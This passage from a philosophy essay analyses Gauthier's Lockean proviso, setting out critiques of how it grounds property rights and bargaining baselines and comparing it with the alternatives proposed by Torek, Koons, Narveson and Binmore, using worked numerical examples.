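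*Gauthier on Rights and Economic Rent* relates this to a distinction in legal theory. A "liability rule" lets other people take something if they pay a value set by someone else, while a "property rule" requires them to get the owner's consent. So far, the farmer has only the weaker protection of a liability rule.

In the third step, people intend to trade, and this changes the verdict on the polluter. Killing her neighbour's fish increases his demand for hers, so she now gains from the harm. Gauthier therefore requires people entering a market to compensate one another fully for the costs they impose. *Gauthier on Rights and Economic Rent* suggests that this reasoning may undermine the right to one's own powers, since a strong and skilled person can also worsen the terms on which a weak and unskilled one trades. Gauthier could answer that, if only two people are trading, the unskilled one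 is still better off than he would be alone. But this answer fails if the skilled person draws away other buyers.

The last step leads to exclusive property. Several families use an island in common, and Eve, the head of one of them, wants part of it for her family alone. Suppose each family gets 10 units from common use. If Eve can be sure of keeping what she plants, she can get 25 from a plot small enough that the other families get 11 each from the remaining land. This leaves nobody worse off, so Gauthier holds that she may enclose the plot. Anyone who returned it to common use would deprive the others of these benefits, and anyone who took it over would gain at Eve's expense. Gauthier concludes that both would violate the proviso, so Eve has an exclusive right to the plot and others need her consent to use what she grows there.

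A right like Eve's lets people specialise and trade instead of each providing for themselves. As Lehning explains, the proviso ensures that each stage leaves everyone with at least as much as they could have expected from the stage before. The proviso doesn't make people equal, because they start with different abilities. Gauthier has also changed the comparison, since he now judges Eve's enclosure against the system of common use rather than against what the other families would have had in her absence.

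### What others may still take

Torek (1994), in *Liberties, Not Rights*, accepts the proviso for the sake of argument but denies that these rights follow from it. He starts with Buchanan's two-person world, in which a scarce good falls on each person. Gauthier thinks that each should keep what falls on her. Torek supposes that the good falls at random and some of it bounces off A's head. If A had not been there, it would have landed on the ground, where B would have found it. So if B takes it, he gets only what he would have had in A's absence. This leaves A worse off, but the proviso permits it because B has not bettered his situation through her.

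The same reasoning applies to land. Suppose a valley has a good field, which yields 30 units, and a poor one, which yields 20. Ann and Ben would each farm the good field if alone, but Ben gets there first, so Ann has only 20 units. On Torek's argument, she may take 10 units of Ben's crop without paying, even if she can't eat it, because this only restores her to the 30 she would have had without him. In one of Torek's examples, a woman allergic to corn seizes a neighbour's crop and burns it to enrich her own soil. He argues that she doesn't violate the proviso either. The crop is the result of the neighbour's labour, but it also contains minerals from land she could otherwise have farmed.

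Ben could then take the 10 units back on the same grounds, since he too would have had 30 if he had been alone. The proviso therefore allows any starting division in which Ann has between 20 and 30 of the 50 units and Ben has the rest. If they could produce 100 units together, Ann's final share could be anything from 45 to 55.

Torek accepts that people would be free to compete for natural resources in this way. They might come to leave one another's crops alone, but out of prudence rather than morality. He adds that Gauthier's theory of bargaining could still start from whatever position resulted. That may be true, but one would have to predict who would win the contest to know what that position was. Part of the baseline would then depend on strength, as it does in Buchanan's theory.

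Torek's objection to Eve's right concerns what Gauthier means by "exclusive use". If it means that others have a duty to keep off her plot, Gauthier is asking whether the existence of a duty violates the proviso, but only actions can violate it. He would also be assuming the duty he wants to establish, because all the benefits come from Eve's secure tenure, which would consist in that duty.

If the phrase means only that other people in fact keep off, Gauthier's question makes sense, but Torek thinks the answer counts against Gauthier. He imagines an islander called Proudhon who takes some of Eve's crop and pays her full compensation. Eve is no worse off than if Proudhon had been absent. The other islanders may be worse off if the benefits of her enclosure disappear, but Proudhon gains nothing from their presence. So he doesn't violate the proviso, although he never asked for Eve's consent.

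Gauthier could reply that Proudhon should have paid whatever price Eve asked. But she is entitled to set a price only if she already has the disputed exclusive right. Torek argues that the correct comparison is still with Proudhon's absence, and that full compensation already covers whatever Eve could have earned by trading with others.

I think this objection succeeds against the fourth step. The islanders may well do better if they respect one another's plots, and this would give them a reason to agree to do so. But property would then result from agreement, as Buchanan held, instead of being something people bring to the bargain.

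### Forced labour on a crowded island

The right to one's own powers is also less secure than it looks. In a case adapted from Gauthier, two men, one much stronger than the other, are stranded on an island that grows 10 units of fruit. The stronger man takes all of it, and the weaker man goes hungry. The proviso allows this because the stronger man would also have had 10 units alone, so he has not bettered his situation. The stronger man, who can't garden, then beats the weaker one until the weaker man grows another 5 units for him. The proviso forbids this because the stronger man now has 5 more units than he would have had alone, and he got them by making the other man worse off.

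Now suppose that the island would have grown 20 units for one man, but a second man's presence damages it so that it grows only 10. The stronger man takes the fruit and forces the other to garden, as before. He again ends up with 15 units, but alone he would have had 20. The forced labour only reduces his loss, so it seems to fall under the exception for avoiding a worsening of one's own position. The proviso may now permit the same beatings because the weaker man's presence damages the island.

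Gauthier counts the pressure that Columbus puts on the natives' land as worsening their situation. The weaker man puts the same kind of pressure on the island, so by the same reasoning the loss he causes should count, even if he causes it merely by being there.

A more promising reply is to assess each act separately. The stronger man could not have forced the weaker man to garden if the weaker man had been absent, so whatever he gets by forcing him is a gain from the weaker man's presence. Gauthier's argument for the right to one's powers seems to rely on this kind of comparison. It would also count against Ann taking Ben's crop, which would not exist without him, but not against B picking up what bounced off A. But Gauthier's definition compares the whole outcome of an interaction with what a person could have expected otherwise. If he applies that definition consistently, whether one man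 may force another to work can depend on how well the man using force would have done alone.

Whether someone worsens another person's situation on Gauthier's test can also depend on who would have taken his place. *Providing for Rights* describes a cruel slave owner with an even crueller neighbour, who would own all the slaves if the first owner were absent. The first owner's slaves are better off than they would be without him, so on this test he doesn't worsen their situation.

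It is also unclear how long an absence we should imagine. A father could treat his daughter very badly before she was worse off than if he had never existed, because she would not have existed either. But if we imagine him absent only for a moment, the test may forbid ordinary competition. When two people who have often helped each other want the same object, the loser would have been better off if the winner had been away that day, and the winner may gain reputation by beating someone. The essay leaves open whether an improved account of bettering and worsening could avoid the problem of the slave owner. Such an account would have to specify what stays the same when a person is absent, and different answers would give the parties different baselines.

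### Whom the proviso protects

The proviso applies only among people who expect to benefit from cooperating. *Gauthier on Rights and Economic Rent* quotes a passage in which Gauthier writes that "there would be no morality" if people could not look forward to agreeing and living together, and that nothing would then justify the proviso.

Whether the proviso protects Ben from Ann's raid depends on how much they can produce together. If the total is 60 units or less, cooperation offers them nothing beyond the 30 that each can grow alone, so the proviso doesn't protect him. If the total is 100, they each get 50 by cooperating on the proviso's terms, so it does. A total of 70 is harder to classify. They would each get 35, which is more than the 30 Ann would have had without Ben but less than the 40 she can get by raiding him. Whether she can expect to benefit from cooperation depends on whether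 we compare the 35 with the 30 or the 40.

Even if they could produce nothing extra together, they would both gain from a truce, because the raid wastes 10 units. *Gauthier on Rights and Economic Rent* notes that Gauthier sometimes seems to imply that nothing would forbid aggression between two such people, but that elsewhere he counts a truce as a form of cooperation. If it is one, the ban on aggression results from their agreement, whereas the proviso was supposed to be a condition that people accept before an agreement is possible. If they bargain over a truce from (40, 10), they split the 10 units it saves, and Ben has to give Ann 15 of his 30 units in return for peace. If the proviso applies first, he keeps all 30.

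Someone with nothing to offer is in a worse position than Ben. Morris (1988), in *The Relation between Self-Interest and Justice in Contractarian Ethics*, quotes David Hume's example of a species that lives among humans and is rational, but is too weak to resist them or make them feel its resentment. Hume thought that justice would not restrain how humans treated such creatures. Gauthier's proviso has a similar implication for anyone with whom cooperation would bring others no gain. The polluter may harm her neighbour only because she gains nothing from his presence, but people who expect no benefit from cooperating with someone may harm that person even when they profit from the harm.

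The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy names severely disabled people, the global poor and animals among those whom a contract for mutual advantage could leave out. One reply it discusses is that many disabled people already contribute, or could with suitable accommodation, so others would gain by including them. Another is that, for those who can't contribute, the contractors might set up insurance that provides care to anyone who needs it. But Gauthier's bargainers know whether they are healthy, and those who are have little reason to pay the same premiums as those who aren't.

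Another reply is that those who can bargain might demand protection for those who can't. Bob might refuse to cooperate with Jane unless she agrees not to harm his dog. Morris reports that Gauthier raised a similar case in discussion and found it troublesome. The protection would depend on how much Bob cared about the dog and on what else he wanted from Jane. It would also require a bargainer who cares about another creature's interests, and Gauthier assumes that his bargainers do not. Under that assumption, a person who has nothing to offer brings no rights to the bargain and has nobody there to ask for any on her behalf.

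## Whether rationality alone requires the proviso

Ann gets more by raiding Ben than by leaving him alone, and if the raid counts towards the baseline, she also gets more of the 100 units they could produce together. The proviso requires her to give up both advantages before the bargaining starts. Gauthier can't persuade her by pointing out that raiding is unfair, because she need not care about fairness. He has to show that she couldn't rely on a deal made without the proviso, and he argues that Ben would have no good reason to keep it.

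### The argument from compliance

Gauthier introduces the argument with a parable about a society of masters and slaves. Keeping the slaves at work by force is expensive for the masters and painful for the slaves, so the two sides strike a bargain. The masters put away the whips and chains, and the slaves agree to keep serving voluntarily. Both sides are better off than before. But the slaves stop serving once the force is gone, because it was their only reason to serve.

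The same could happen to Ann if she and Ben had only a truce to bargain over. Starting from (40, 10), they would end up at (45, 15), and Ben would hand over half his crop every year. But once Ann had stopped raiding, Ben could keep all 30 units by refusing to hand any over.

Gauthier's argument has five steps:

1. Cooperation works well only if people keep their agreements willingly, because forcing them to do so uses up much of the surplus.
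2. People will not willingly keep an agreement whose terms include what others gained by coercing them.
3. The threat of renewed coercion can't replace willingness, because nobody would gain from carrying it out.
4. Anyone who accepted such terms would encourage others to coerce people before bargaining with them.
5. Rational people will therefore cooperate only from a baseline that excludes taking advantage, and the proviso describes that baseline.

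Lehning quotes Gauthier's remark that "fair procedures yield an impartial outcome only from an impartial initial position". By itself, the remark would persuade only someone who wanted an impartial outcome. The compliance argument is supposed to give everyone else a reason to accept the same starting point.

Gauthier's argument for the proviso relies on a distinction between two kinds of trustworthy people. A broadly compliant person will keep any deal that leaves her better off than she would be if nobody cooperated. A narrowly compliant person will keep a deal only if it gives her at least a fair share. He holds that narrow compliance is the rational disposition and that accepting the proviso is part of it.

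### Leaving a deal and wanting a better one

Few of Gauthier's critics would deny that using force has serious drawbacks. Binmore puts even more weight on willing compliance than Gauthier does. He thinks people can't bind themselves without some means of enforcement, so an agreement will last only if each party always has a reason to keep it. Gauthier and his critics disagree about which agreements meet that condition.

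The parable is convincing about the slaves because they would be better off if the masters disappeared. Ben is in the same position under the truce. But if he and Ann can produce 100 units together, a bargain from (40, 10) gives him 35, and he would have only 30 if he left the deal and Ann let him farm in peace. He therefore has a reason to keep the deal even if the raids have stopped for good. He would prefer 50, but that doesn't give him a reason to leave.

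So the parable supports a floor under the final deal. People won't willingly keep an agreement that gives them less than they could get if the others left them alone. This is a claim about self-interest, so Gauthier's figures of (30, 30) can serve as the floor without any moral judgement. But divisions of 65 and 35 or 70 and 30 also meet this floor. To reach 50 and 50, Gauthier needs people to use the floor as a baseline and measure their gains from it, and the example of the freed slaves provides no reason to do that.

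The claim that the masters' threat is empty also depends on the numbers. According to Torek, Gauthier's reason is that a return to the natural distribution would benefit no one. That is true compared with the truce, under which Ann has 45 and Ben has 15, since both would lose 5 if the raids resumed. But if Ben stops paying, Ann can no longer have 45. She gets 30 if she leaves him alone and 40 if she raids him, so she will raid him. The masters in the parable are helpless only if they can't get the chains back, or if they would lose more by using them than they would gain from the slaves' work.

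Ann has less reason to raid when cooperation is more productive. If she and Ben can produce T units together, the proviso's terms give her T/2, while raiding gives her 40, so she would rather raid whenever T is less than 80. Both would do better cooperating on the proviso's terms than farming alone whenever T is more than 60. When T is between 60 and 80, then, cooperation could benefit both, but Ann, the stronger party, would still do better by raiding.

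Gauthier partly anticipates this. He distinguishes compliance from acquiescence, in which a weaker person goes along with unfair terms because she can get nothing better. He argues that cooperation without the proviso tends to be unstable and depends on ideology, entrenched history and differences in technology, all of which undermine people's equal rationality. He treats better technology as a kind of superior rationality, since it makes people better at achieving their ends.

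This reply concedes a great deal, because it limits Gauthier's argument to people whose power is roughly equal, and unequal power is the main reason anyone would need the proviso. It also changes what "rational" means. Gauthier originally called people rational if they maximise their expected utility, and Ben can do that without a sword.

Ideology raises a different problem, because it can make people willing to serve. *Providing for Rights* imagines a father called Manny who stunts his children's development and trains them to want nothing except to serve him, which they do gladly. It argues that Manny doesn't even violate the proviso, since his children's preferences are better satisfied than they would be without him. Gauthier could reply that he counts only considered preferences, and that Manny's children have had too little experience to form any. But the reply doesn't restore the link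 between exploitation and instability, because a master who could train his slaves this way would not need to coerce them, and his arrangement might last longer than a fair one.

### Why a weak party might accept

Even people who see that a deal is unfair may do best to accept it. Jody Kraus and Jules Coleman made this objection to narrow compliance, and Koons (1994), in *Gauthier and the Rationality of Justice*, modelled it as a game. Each of three people chooses to be narrowly compliant, broadly compliant or "unjust". An unjust person keeps agreements but makes only those that give her an unfairly large share. The first two columns of payoffs below show what one person gets from narrow or broad compliance, given the other two people's choices.

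| The other two people | Narrow | Broad | Narrow, after Koons's repair | Broad, after Koons's repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both unjust | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| One unjust, one broad | 2 | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| One unjust, one narrow | 2 | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| Both broad | 5 | 5 | 0 | 5 |
| One broad, one narrow | 5 | 5 | 2 | 4 |
| Both narrow | 5 | 5 | 5 | 0 |

In the original game, a broad person never does worse than a narrow one, and she does better whenever somebody is unjust, because she can deal with that person as well. Narrow people benefit everyone by making injustice unprofitable, and broad people free-ride on this benefit because they don't give up any deals. If people drift towards broad compliance for this reason, injustice becomes profitable again.

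Koons repairs the argument by making narrow people stricter. They refuse to deal with anyone who would impose or accept unfair terms, and they deal only with people who are equally strict. If everyone else is narrow in this way, anyone who becomes broad loses all her partners, and her payoff falls from 5 to 0. Peter Danielson had proposed a milder version, in which people refuse to deal with those who accept unfair terms but still deal with those who tolerate such people. Koons argues that this only creates another kind of free rider, and that cooperation then breaks down step by step.

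The repair shows that a society of people who insist on fair terms can sustain itself. But as the last two columns show, insisting on fair terms is better than accepting unfair ones only if the other two people already insist on them. In another stable outcome, two unjust people exploit one broad person. She gets 1 while they get 4 each, and she would get nothing if she insisted on fair terms. Slaves whose neighbours all accept the masters' terms are in much the same position. Koons stipulated the payoffs, but the same problem arises whenever a bad deal is better than none and one person's refusal doesn't change anyone else's behaviour.

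### Rewarding predation

Even if Ben would gain by accepting unfair terms today, others might learn from his acceptance that they can gain by raiding. Koons also constructs a careful version of this argument. Two people choose a baseline and whether to prey on each other. If they measure gains from a baseline without coercion, preying can't improve anyone's share. They get 3 each if neither preys and 2 each if either does. If they measure gains from their actual situation before the contract, a lone predator gets 4 and the victim gets 1. Each does better by preying whatever the other does, so they end up with 2 each. Both would therefore prefer the baseline without coercion.

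Koons finds a flaw in this argument. The baseline need not be a situation anyone has been in. People could work out what each would get in a Hobbesian state of nature, given their native strength and talents, while ignoring anything anyone has spent on attack or defence. Ann could not then improve her terms by raiding Ben or buying a sword. They could set the baseline at (40, 10) without any raids, and Ann would get 65 units simply because she was born stronger.

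This baseline would be hard to apply. Ann would have an incentive to exaggerate her strength, and a raid would be a good way to demonstrate it. Koons himself says that a workable standard of fairness must be fairly simple, given the limited information people have. Gauthier's baseline is also hypothetical, since it depends on what Ben would have grown in Ann's absence, but one can estimate this from what he grows when she leaves him alone. In many societies that may be a good practical reason to prefer Gauthier's baseline, but the reason concerns ease of measurement and would disappear if everyone could see how a fight would end.

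Rational people therefore have good reason not to let anyone get better bargaining terms by actually preying on others, but it doesn't follow that they should ignore the power to do so.

### Either side can refuse

Suppose Ben commits to rejecting any share below 50. If Ann believes him, she does best to agree, because 50 is more than the 40 she gets by raiding. But Ann could also commit to rejecting any share below 65. If Ben believes her, he does best to accept 35, because the raid would leave him with 10. Each would be refusing a deal that is better than no deal in order to get a better one. Gauthier needs to explain why rationality supports Ben's refusal and not Ann's.

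His explanation is that the parties are equally rational, so none of them can expect others to accept terms that they would reject in the others' place. But Ann can state her demand as a general rule: each person gets what they would have had in a fight, plus half of what peace and cooperation add. She can sincerely say she would accept 35 if she were the weaker one. Ben's rule is equally general, and he would accept 50 if he were the stronger one. The two rules rely on different facts about people, and equal rationality doesn't settle which facts should count. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a continuing dispute over such assumptions. Thrasher (2014) objects that treating the parties as symmetrically placed is a substantive constraint that contractarians are not entitled to, while Thoma (2015) defends such assumptions.

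Self-interest, if anything, favours Ann, who has more reason to hold out because she has less to lose. If Ben rejects 35 in the hope of 50, he risks ending up with 10, so the gamble is worth taking only if he thinks there is at least a 62.5% chance that Ann will give way (10 + 0.625 × 40 = 35). If Ann rejects 50 in the hope of 65, she risks ending up with 40, so she needs only a 40% chance that Ben will give way (40 + 0.4 × 25 = 50).

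Gauthier's best reply is probably that predators usually have more than one victim. In another of Koons's games, one person is strong but unproductive and two are weak but productive. On the strong person's terms, the weak ones get 1 each. If they cooperate without her, they get 2 each, so they can safely reject her terms. They can then insist on a baseline without coercion, which gives them 3 each. She gets 2 by agreeing and nothing by refusing, so she has to accept.

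Here the weak have a reason to refuse and the strong person has a reason to give in, and neither reason depends on fairness. But this happens only because the weak are stronger together than she is. If they couldn't resist her, the same reasoning would favour her terms. Koons also denies that the example supports Gauthier's baseline. He thinks it shows instead that nobody can claim so much that the others would do better without her. One can impose this limit while still measuring everyone's gains from a Hobbesian state of nature.

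### Why this baseline in particular

Even if the weak manage to exclude coercion from the baseline, they still have to decide what to put in its place. Torek grants for the sake of argument that rational people would reject a coercive starting point, but denies that they would have to accept Gauthier's distribution. As his example of the two fields showed, the proviso itself does not determine how natural resources are divided.

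Binmore objects to the way Gauthier chooses the baseline. He understands why Gauthier wants the criteria he proposes, but finds that the arguments for them have "an ad hoc flavor". He thinks the baseline should follow inevitably from the description of the situation in which people choose their principles, not from a theorist's choice.

Gauthier does have a general argument for the proviso, which Lehning quotes. The proviso is supposed to be both the weakest constraint that makes interaction mutually beneficial as far as possible and the strongest that leaves people free to pursue their own interests. If only one constraint met both conditions, choosing it wouldn't be ad hoc. But the polluter in Gauthier's own example casts doubt on this. The proviso lets her kill her neighbour's fish because she gains nothing from his presence, even if she could bury her waste at no extra cost. A slightly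 stricter rule against needless harm would protect him without making her worse off. Making the prohibition depend on whether she profits is also odd from the standpoint of compliance. Her neighbour has reason to resent an arrangement because of his own loss, and he loses just as many fish either way.

The case becomes harder when the two want to trade. Suppose the waste costs the neighbour 20 units and disposing of it cleanly would cost 10. She could pay the 10 herself, or he could pay her 10 to do it. Both arrangements end the pollution and save 10 units overall. They differ only in who pays, which depends on whether the baseline includes her freedom to pollute. Gauthier thinks she should pay, because a general practice of shifting costs onto others wouldn't benefit everyone in proportion to what they contribute. But calculating each person's benefit requires a baseline. If the baseline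 includes the pollution, the neighbour who pays 10 to avoid a loss of 20 has gained from the arrangement. So Gauthier's rule for dividing gains can't justify the baseline without circularity.

Koons thinks the choice of a standard is mostly a coordination problem. Suppose two people must choose between two standards. One person would get 3 under the first and 2 under the second, the other would get 2 and 3, and both would get nothing if they insisted on different standards. Either standard is stable once both adopt it. Koons suggests people will settle on whichever stands out most, often because they already use it, just as rowers keep to a rhythm they have found by trial and error. A society that has long measured claims from an old conquest may go on doing so, however arbitrary that looks from outside. Koons also thinks the Hobbesian baseline is the obvious one before any further argument,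 since that is where people would end up if they withdrew from the scheme.

### Advantages the proviso leaves in place

The proviso removes bargaining power that comes from coercion, but not power that comes from talent. Gunnarsson (2000), in *From here to pre-social agreement*, asks whether this undermines what he calls the renegotiation argument. That argument is addressed to people living under today's unequal arrangements who want to maximise their utility but also want nobody to be coerced. According to the argument, if such people kept renegotiating their arrangements, they would arrive at terms based on Gauthier's initial situation.

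Gunnarsson replies on behalf of a "pure utility maximizer", who can object that repeated bargaining need not lead there, because Gauthier gives the better endowed an advantage that should itself be open to bargaining. If Ben can grow 30 units and a third farmer only 10, the proviso lets Ben count the difference in his favour. Gauthier would say that Ben takes nothing from anyone by being good at farming. That is true, but it explains why Ben's advantage is innocent without giving the utility maximiser a reason to accept it. Binmore raises a similar doubt about property when he asks why the have-nots should honour the rights of the haves if they have the power to do something about it. The poor can threaten to withhold cooperation from a talented farmer just as they can from a thief.

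People can also gain bargaining power by acting together. In another of Koons's examples, three people can choose between an even scheme, which gives them 2 each, and an uneven one, which gives the first two 3 each and the third 1.5. Each has a baseline of 0 and can claim at most 4. The even scheme gives everyone half of their maximum claim, while the uneven one gives the third person only three-eighths, so Gauthier's rule selects the even scheme.

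Now suppose that the first two commit to each other before they talk to the third. They can produce 1 each without him, so 1 becomes their new baseline, and as a bloc they can claim up to 5 each. The even scheme gives each of them only a quarter of their greatest possible gain, because (2 − 1)/(5 − 1) = 1/4. The uneven scheme gives each of them half of that gain, and the third person three-eighths of his. The smallest fraction is larger under the uneven scheme, so the rule now selects that one.

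Koons describes this as a model of the tyranny of the majority. The first two people's alliance leaves the third with 1.5 instead of 2. The proviso seems to permit this, because its baseline is what he would have had in the others' absence, which is nothing. The rule is impartial in that it treats all bargainers alike, but the result still depends on who has already allied with whom.

The same paper also contains an argument more favorable to Gauthier. As a society grows, each extra person usually adds less to what the others can produce. Koons argues that each person's share will then come close to what that person adds, whatever the baseline, so disputes over the state of nature gradually cease to matter. This argument depends on people bargaining one at a time, which they often don't do in large societies. In Koons's own account of a monarchy, the ruler allies with a small band of supporters,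 then with the army and officials, and only then makes terms with everyone else.

### Rights that come before the agreement

Gauthier holds that some basic principles of impartiality come before any actual agreement. For this reason Harman (1988), in *Rationality in Agreement*, calls the title of Gauthier's book potentially misleading. The title suggests that all of morality comes from agreement. Gauthier also holds that rights come before agreement. Lehning finds this odd in a contract theory and suggests two agreements instead, the first on people's rights and the second on how to divide the surplus.

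This would only move the problem, since the first agreement would need its own baseline. If people bargained over rights from the natural distribution, they would be following Buchanan, and Ann's strength would help determine what Ben owned. If they bargained from the proviso, they would be assuming the rights they were supposed to agree on. Every bargain has to start from something nobody has bargained over, so Gauthier is entitled to put something before the agreement, but he has to give a non-moral reason for putting the proviso there.

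Gauthier also defends the proviso from the standpoint of an ideal actor who knows that she is a particular person but not which one. Since she might be the victim, she would forbid anyone to gain at another's expense. Gauthier hopes to show that she and the self-interested bargainers would choose the same principle. Lehning suspects that both arguments beg the question. This is easiest to confirm for the ideal actor, because her ignorance is meant to make her choice impartial. Ann knows that she is the stronger of the two, and she can ask why she should care what she would choose if she didn't know this.

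Lehning also observes that Gauthier equates morality with impartiality, impartiality with justice, and justice with not taking advantage, and says that the proviso expresses the idea of not taking advantage. These definitions make the proviso moral, but they don't give Ann a reason to obey it. This matters little to a reader who already believes in natural rights. *Providing for Rights*, for example, rejects Gauthier's version of the proviso but regards a starting point free of rights violations as a major attraction of his theory. Gauthier, however, wanted to persuade people who don't believe in natural rights.

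### The dilemma

If the proviso rests on the judgement that nobody should profit from coercion, then the people dividing the surplus have already accepted an important part of morality before they bargain. In Ann and Ben's case, that judgement accounts for the whole difference between 65 and 50. If Gauthier drops it, nothing in the theory rules out (40, 10) as the starting point, and the outcome reflects what Rawls called threat advantage. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy presents this as a general difficulty for contractarians, and says that the need to secure compliance must drive the choice of a starting point. Jan Narveson and, later, Gauthier looked for other ways to address the difficulty.

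The compliance argument establishes some things without moral premises. Force takes effort and resources, so people have a reason to prefer agreements that others will keep willingly. People won't keep a deal that leaves them worse off than if the others had left them alone, unless someone can force or train them to. They also have a reason not to reward actual predation. It isn't true in general that nobody would gain by returning to coercion, though it is true when cooperation is productive enough or coercion takes enough resources. The argument also doesn't show that rational people must measure their gains from the proviso's baseline, because doing so requires them to ignore differences in power even when nobody has used that power.

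One could instead defend the proviso as a useful convention. Someone who violates the proviso may lose more in future cooperation than she gains if people have roughly equal power, deal with one another often and mostly refuse to cooperate with predators. Ann would then have a reason to accept (30, 30) that didn't depend on fairness. Such a proviso would avoid the first half of the dilemma because it would rest on facts about what people want and how others will respond.

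It would only partly avoid the second half. The convention would protect Ben because Ann needed willing partners, and it would stop protecting him if she found an easier way to control him. Other conventions, including some that favour the strong, could be just as stable, and which one people adopted might depend on an old conquest or on who had been able to hold out longest. It could be rational for people to keep to the proviso once most of their neighbours did, but rationality alone wouldn't require them to choose it in the first place.

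## Other ways of fixing the starting point

If people have reason to keep to the proviso once most of their neighbours do, perhaps they could agree to adopt it. The libertarian philosopher Jan Narveson makes the proviso the first thing people agree on, whereas Gauthier uses it to limit what they may bring to the bargain. Narveson therefore does not have to show that the proviso binds people who have agreed to nothing. On his account, people accept it because each gains more from being safe than she loses by leaving others alone.

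### Agreeing on the proviso first

This approach works well for people of similar strength. Suppose Ann and Ben could each grow 30 units in peace, but would each end up with 20 if they raided each other. An agreement only to stop raiding would raise both from 20 to 30, so both have reason to sign it. Any further bargaining starts from 30 units each, a point they can reach without appealing to fairness.

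In the original example, Ann gets 40 units by raiding and Ben is left with 10, so a ban on raiding without compensation would reduce her share by 10. She would still agree to it if the only alternative were to go on raiding forever, because peace would make cooperation possible and raise her share to 50. But she can also ask Ben to compensate her for agreeing. If they split the gains from a truce equally, Ann gets 45 and Ben gets 15. Cooperation then adds another 40 units, which they also split equally, so they end up with 65 and 35, the same as in a single bargain from (40, 10). Each stage adds equal amounts to both shares, so the gap stays at 30 however many stages there are.

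The first agreement starts from what happens without any agreement, so there is no infinite regress. But this leads back to Buchanan's natural distribution, as does the idea of a separate agreement on rights.

A defender could reply that the strong are less secure than they look. Hobbes observed that even the weakest person can kill the strongest, by stealth or with the help of others. If Ann has a one in four chance of losing everything to Ben's revenge, her 40 units are worth only 30 to her on average. She would then lose nothing by accepting a bare ban. But she would still bargain from (30, 10) and could hold out for 60 of the 100 units. Bargaining would lead to the proviso's terms only if she and Ben had about equally much to lose from a fight. Narveson's version can therefore do without a moral premise, but it no longer guarantees that people will agree on the proviso.

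### Starting from where people are

Binmore also wants the baseline to be a matter of fact, but he looks for it in people's present situation instead of an imagined anarchy. He first distinguishes two meanings of "no agreement." The talks may end for good because one party leaves to take up its best alternative, which forces the other to do the same. He calls the resulting payoffs the exit point. Or the talks may drag on, and he calls what the parties get in the meantime the impasse point. In a wage dispute, the exit point is what the workers could earn in other jobs and what the firm could earn without them. The impasse point is what each side gets during a strike.

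Labour economists traditionally used the exit point as the disagreement point. Binmore sees little to be said for this unless the parties can somehow bind themselves to walk out. His argument relies on a model by the economist Ariel Rubinstein, in which two sides take turns to make offers and each round of delay reduces the value of a deal. Suppose that there are 100 units to divide, that an impasse brings both sides nothing, and that a deal one round later is worth only a fraction δ as much. The side that receives an offer will accept it if it is at least as good as refusing and making the next offer. So if the proposer gets a, the other side must get δa:

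a + δa = 100, so a = 100/(1 + δ)

The proposer gets about 52.6 units when δ is 0.9 and about 50.3 when δ is 0.99. As the time between offers shrinks towards zero, the advantage of going first disappears and each side gets 50, which is Nash's solution with the impasse point as the disagreement point.

Now let the workers leave for other jobs if they wish, and suppose that the firm would get nothing without them.

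| Workers' income in other jobs | Workers' share if gains count from the exit point | Workers' share if gains count from the impasse point |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 | 50 |
| 30 | 65 | 50 |
| 60 | 80 | 60 |

Workers who could earn 30 elsewhere won't leave a firm that offers them 50, so the firm can ignore their threat to leave. If they could earn 60 elsewhere, the firm has to match that but needn't pay more. The exit point sets a floor under the deal, while the parties measure their gains from the impasse point. Gauthier's argument from compliance likewise supported a floor but not a baseline.

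Ann and Ben's shares depend on what happens while they talk. Suppose they already live in peace and each keeps growing 30 units during the negotiations. Ann could break off the talks and raid Ben for a total of 40, but a deal from (30, 30) gets her 50. The raid is only an exit option, and it is worth less than the deal, so it adds nothing to her share. If she is already raiding him and continues during the talks, the impasse point is (40, 10) and she gets 65.

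In the peaceful case, Gauthier's division follows without the proviso. But Ann could raid Ben during the talks without ending them, so something must explain why she doesn't. Perhaps other neighbours would punish her or stop trading with her. If nothing restrains her, Binmore's method takes the raid as its starting point.

He would not regard this as a defect. He denies that a theorist can select a baseline at all, because he thinks a theory of the social contract has to explain people's duties and so can't assume any. He illustrates the point with a firm whose managers and workers are stuck with wasteful practices. Suppose the workers now get 30 and the managers 20, when reform could produce 100. An equal split of the gains would give the workers 55 and the managers 45. But reform requires both sides to give up old privileges that they may not be able to get back. If the managers' income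 rose to 40 before the workers' income rose, the managers could stop and demand new talks. An equal split of the remaining gains would then give the managers 55 and the workers 45.

The workers therefore have reason to accept only a reform in which both sides' gains grow together, so that renegotiating at any stage would lead to the same final division. Binmore says it would definitely be wrong to measure these gains from the collapse of the firm unless the parties could commit themselves to threats. The firm's collapse corresponds here to Hobbes's state of nature.

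An impasse point involves no moral judgement, but it isn't neutral between rich and poor. In Rubinstein's model, the less patient side gets less. If the workers discount the future at twice the firm's rate, their share of the 100 units falls from a half to a third. People without savings can't wait long for a deal, so an old injustice can affect the division through their impatience as well as through the baseline.

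The more serious problem is that a theory of this kind gives no grounds for criticising the present situation if nothing in it is wasted. Binmore accepts that a morality based on mutual consent can't move a society away from an efficient equilibrium, because somebody would lose by the change and refuse. He admits that this sounds "more than a little Panglossian", after the character in Voltaire who thinks that all is for the best. If Ann now gets 65 units and Ben 35, and they produce as much as they can, Ben has no case for a larger share. If Ben had the power to disrupt the arrangement, Binmore would say that it was never in equilibrium.

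Binmore adds a device that favours equality. His bargainers negotiate without knowing which of the two people they will turn out to be, and think each equally likely. Ann can object, as she could to Gauthier's ideal actor, that she does know who she is. Binmore later answered that human beings have evolved a sense of fairness that already works roughly this way. If so, the device depends on a fact about human beings, and a rational creature that had evolved differently would have no reason to use it.

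### Gauthier's later view

In "Twenty-Five On", a 2013 article marking the anniversary of his book, Gauthier himself gave up the view that a rational person always maximises her own utility given what others do. Hurley's *Rational Deliberation*, a review of Gauthier's collected later papers, explains the change with the Prisoner's Dilemma. Two prisoners will both serve less time if both stay silent than if both confess, but each does better by confessing whatever the other does. On the orthodox theory, rational prisoners confess, but the later Gauthier holds that they stay silent, provided each can expect the same of the other. He finds it implausible that people could interact fully rationally and yet miss benefits that some of them could have had without making anyone else worse off.

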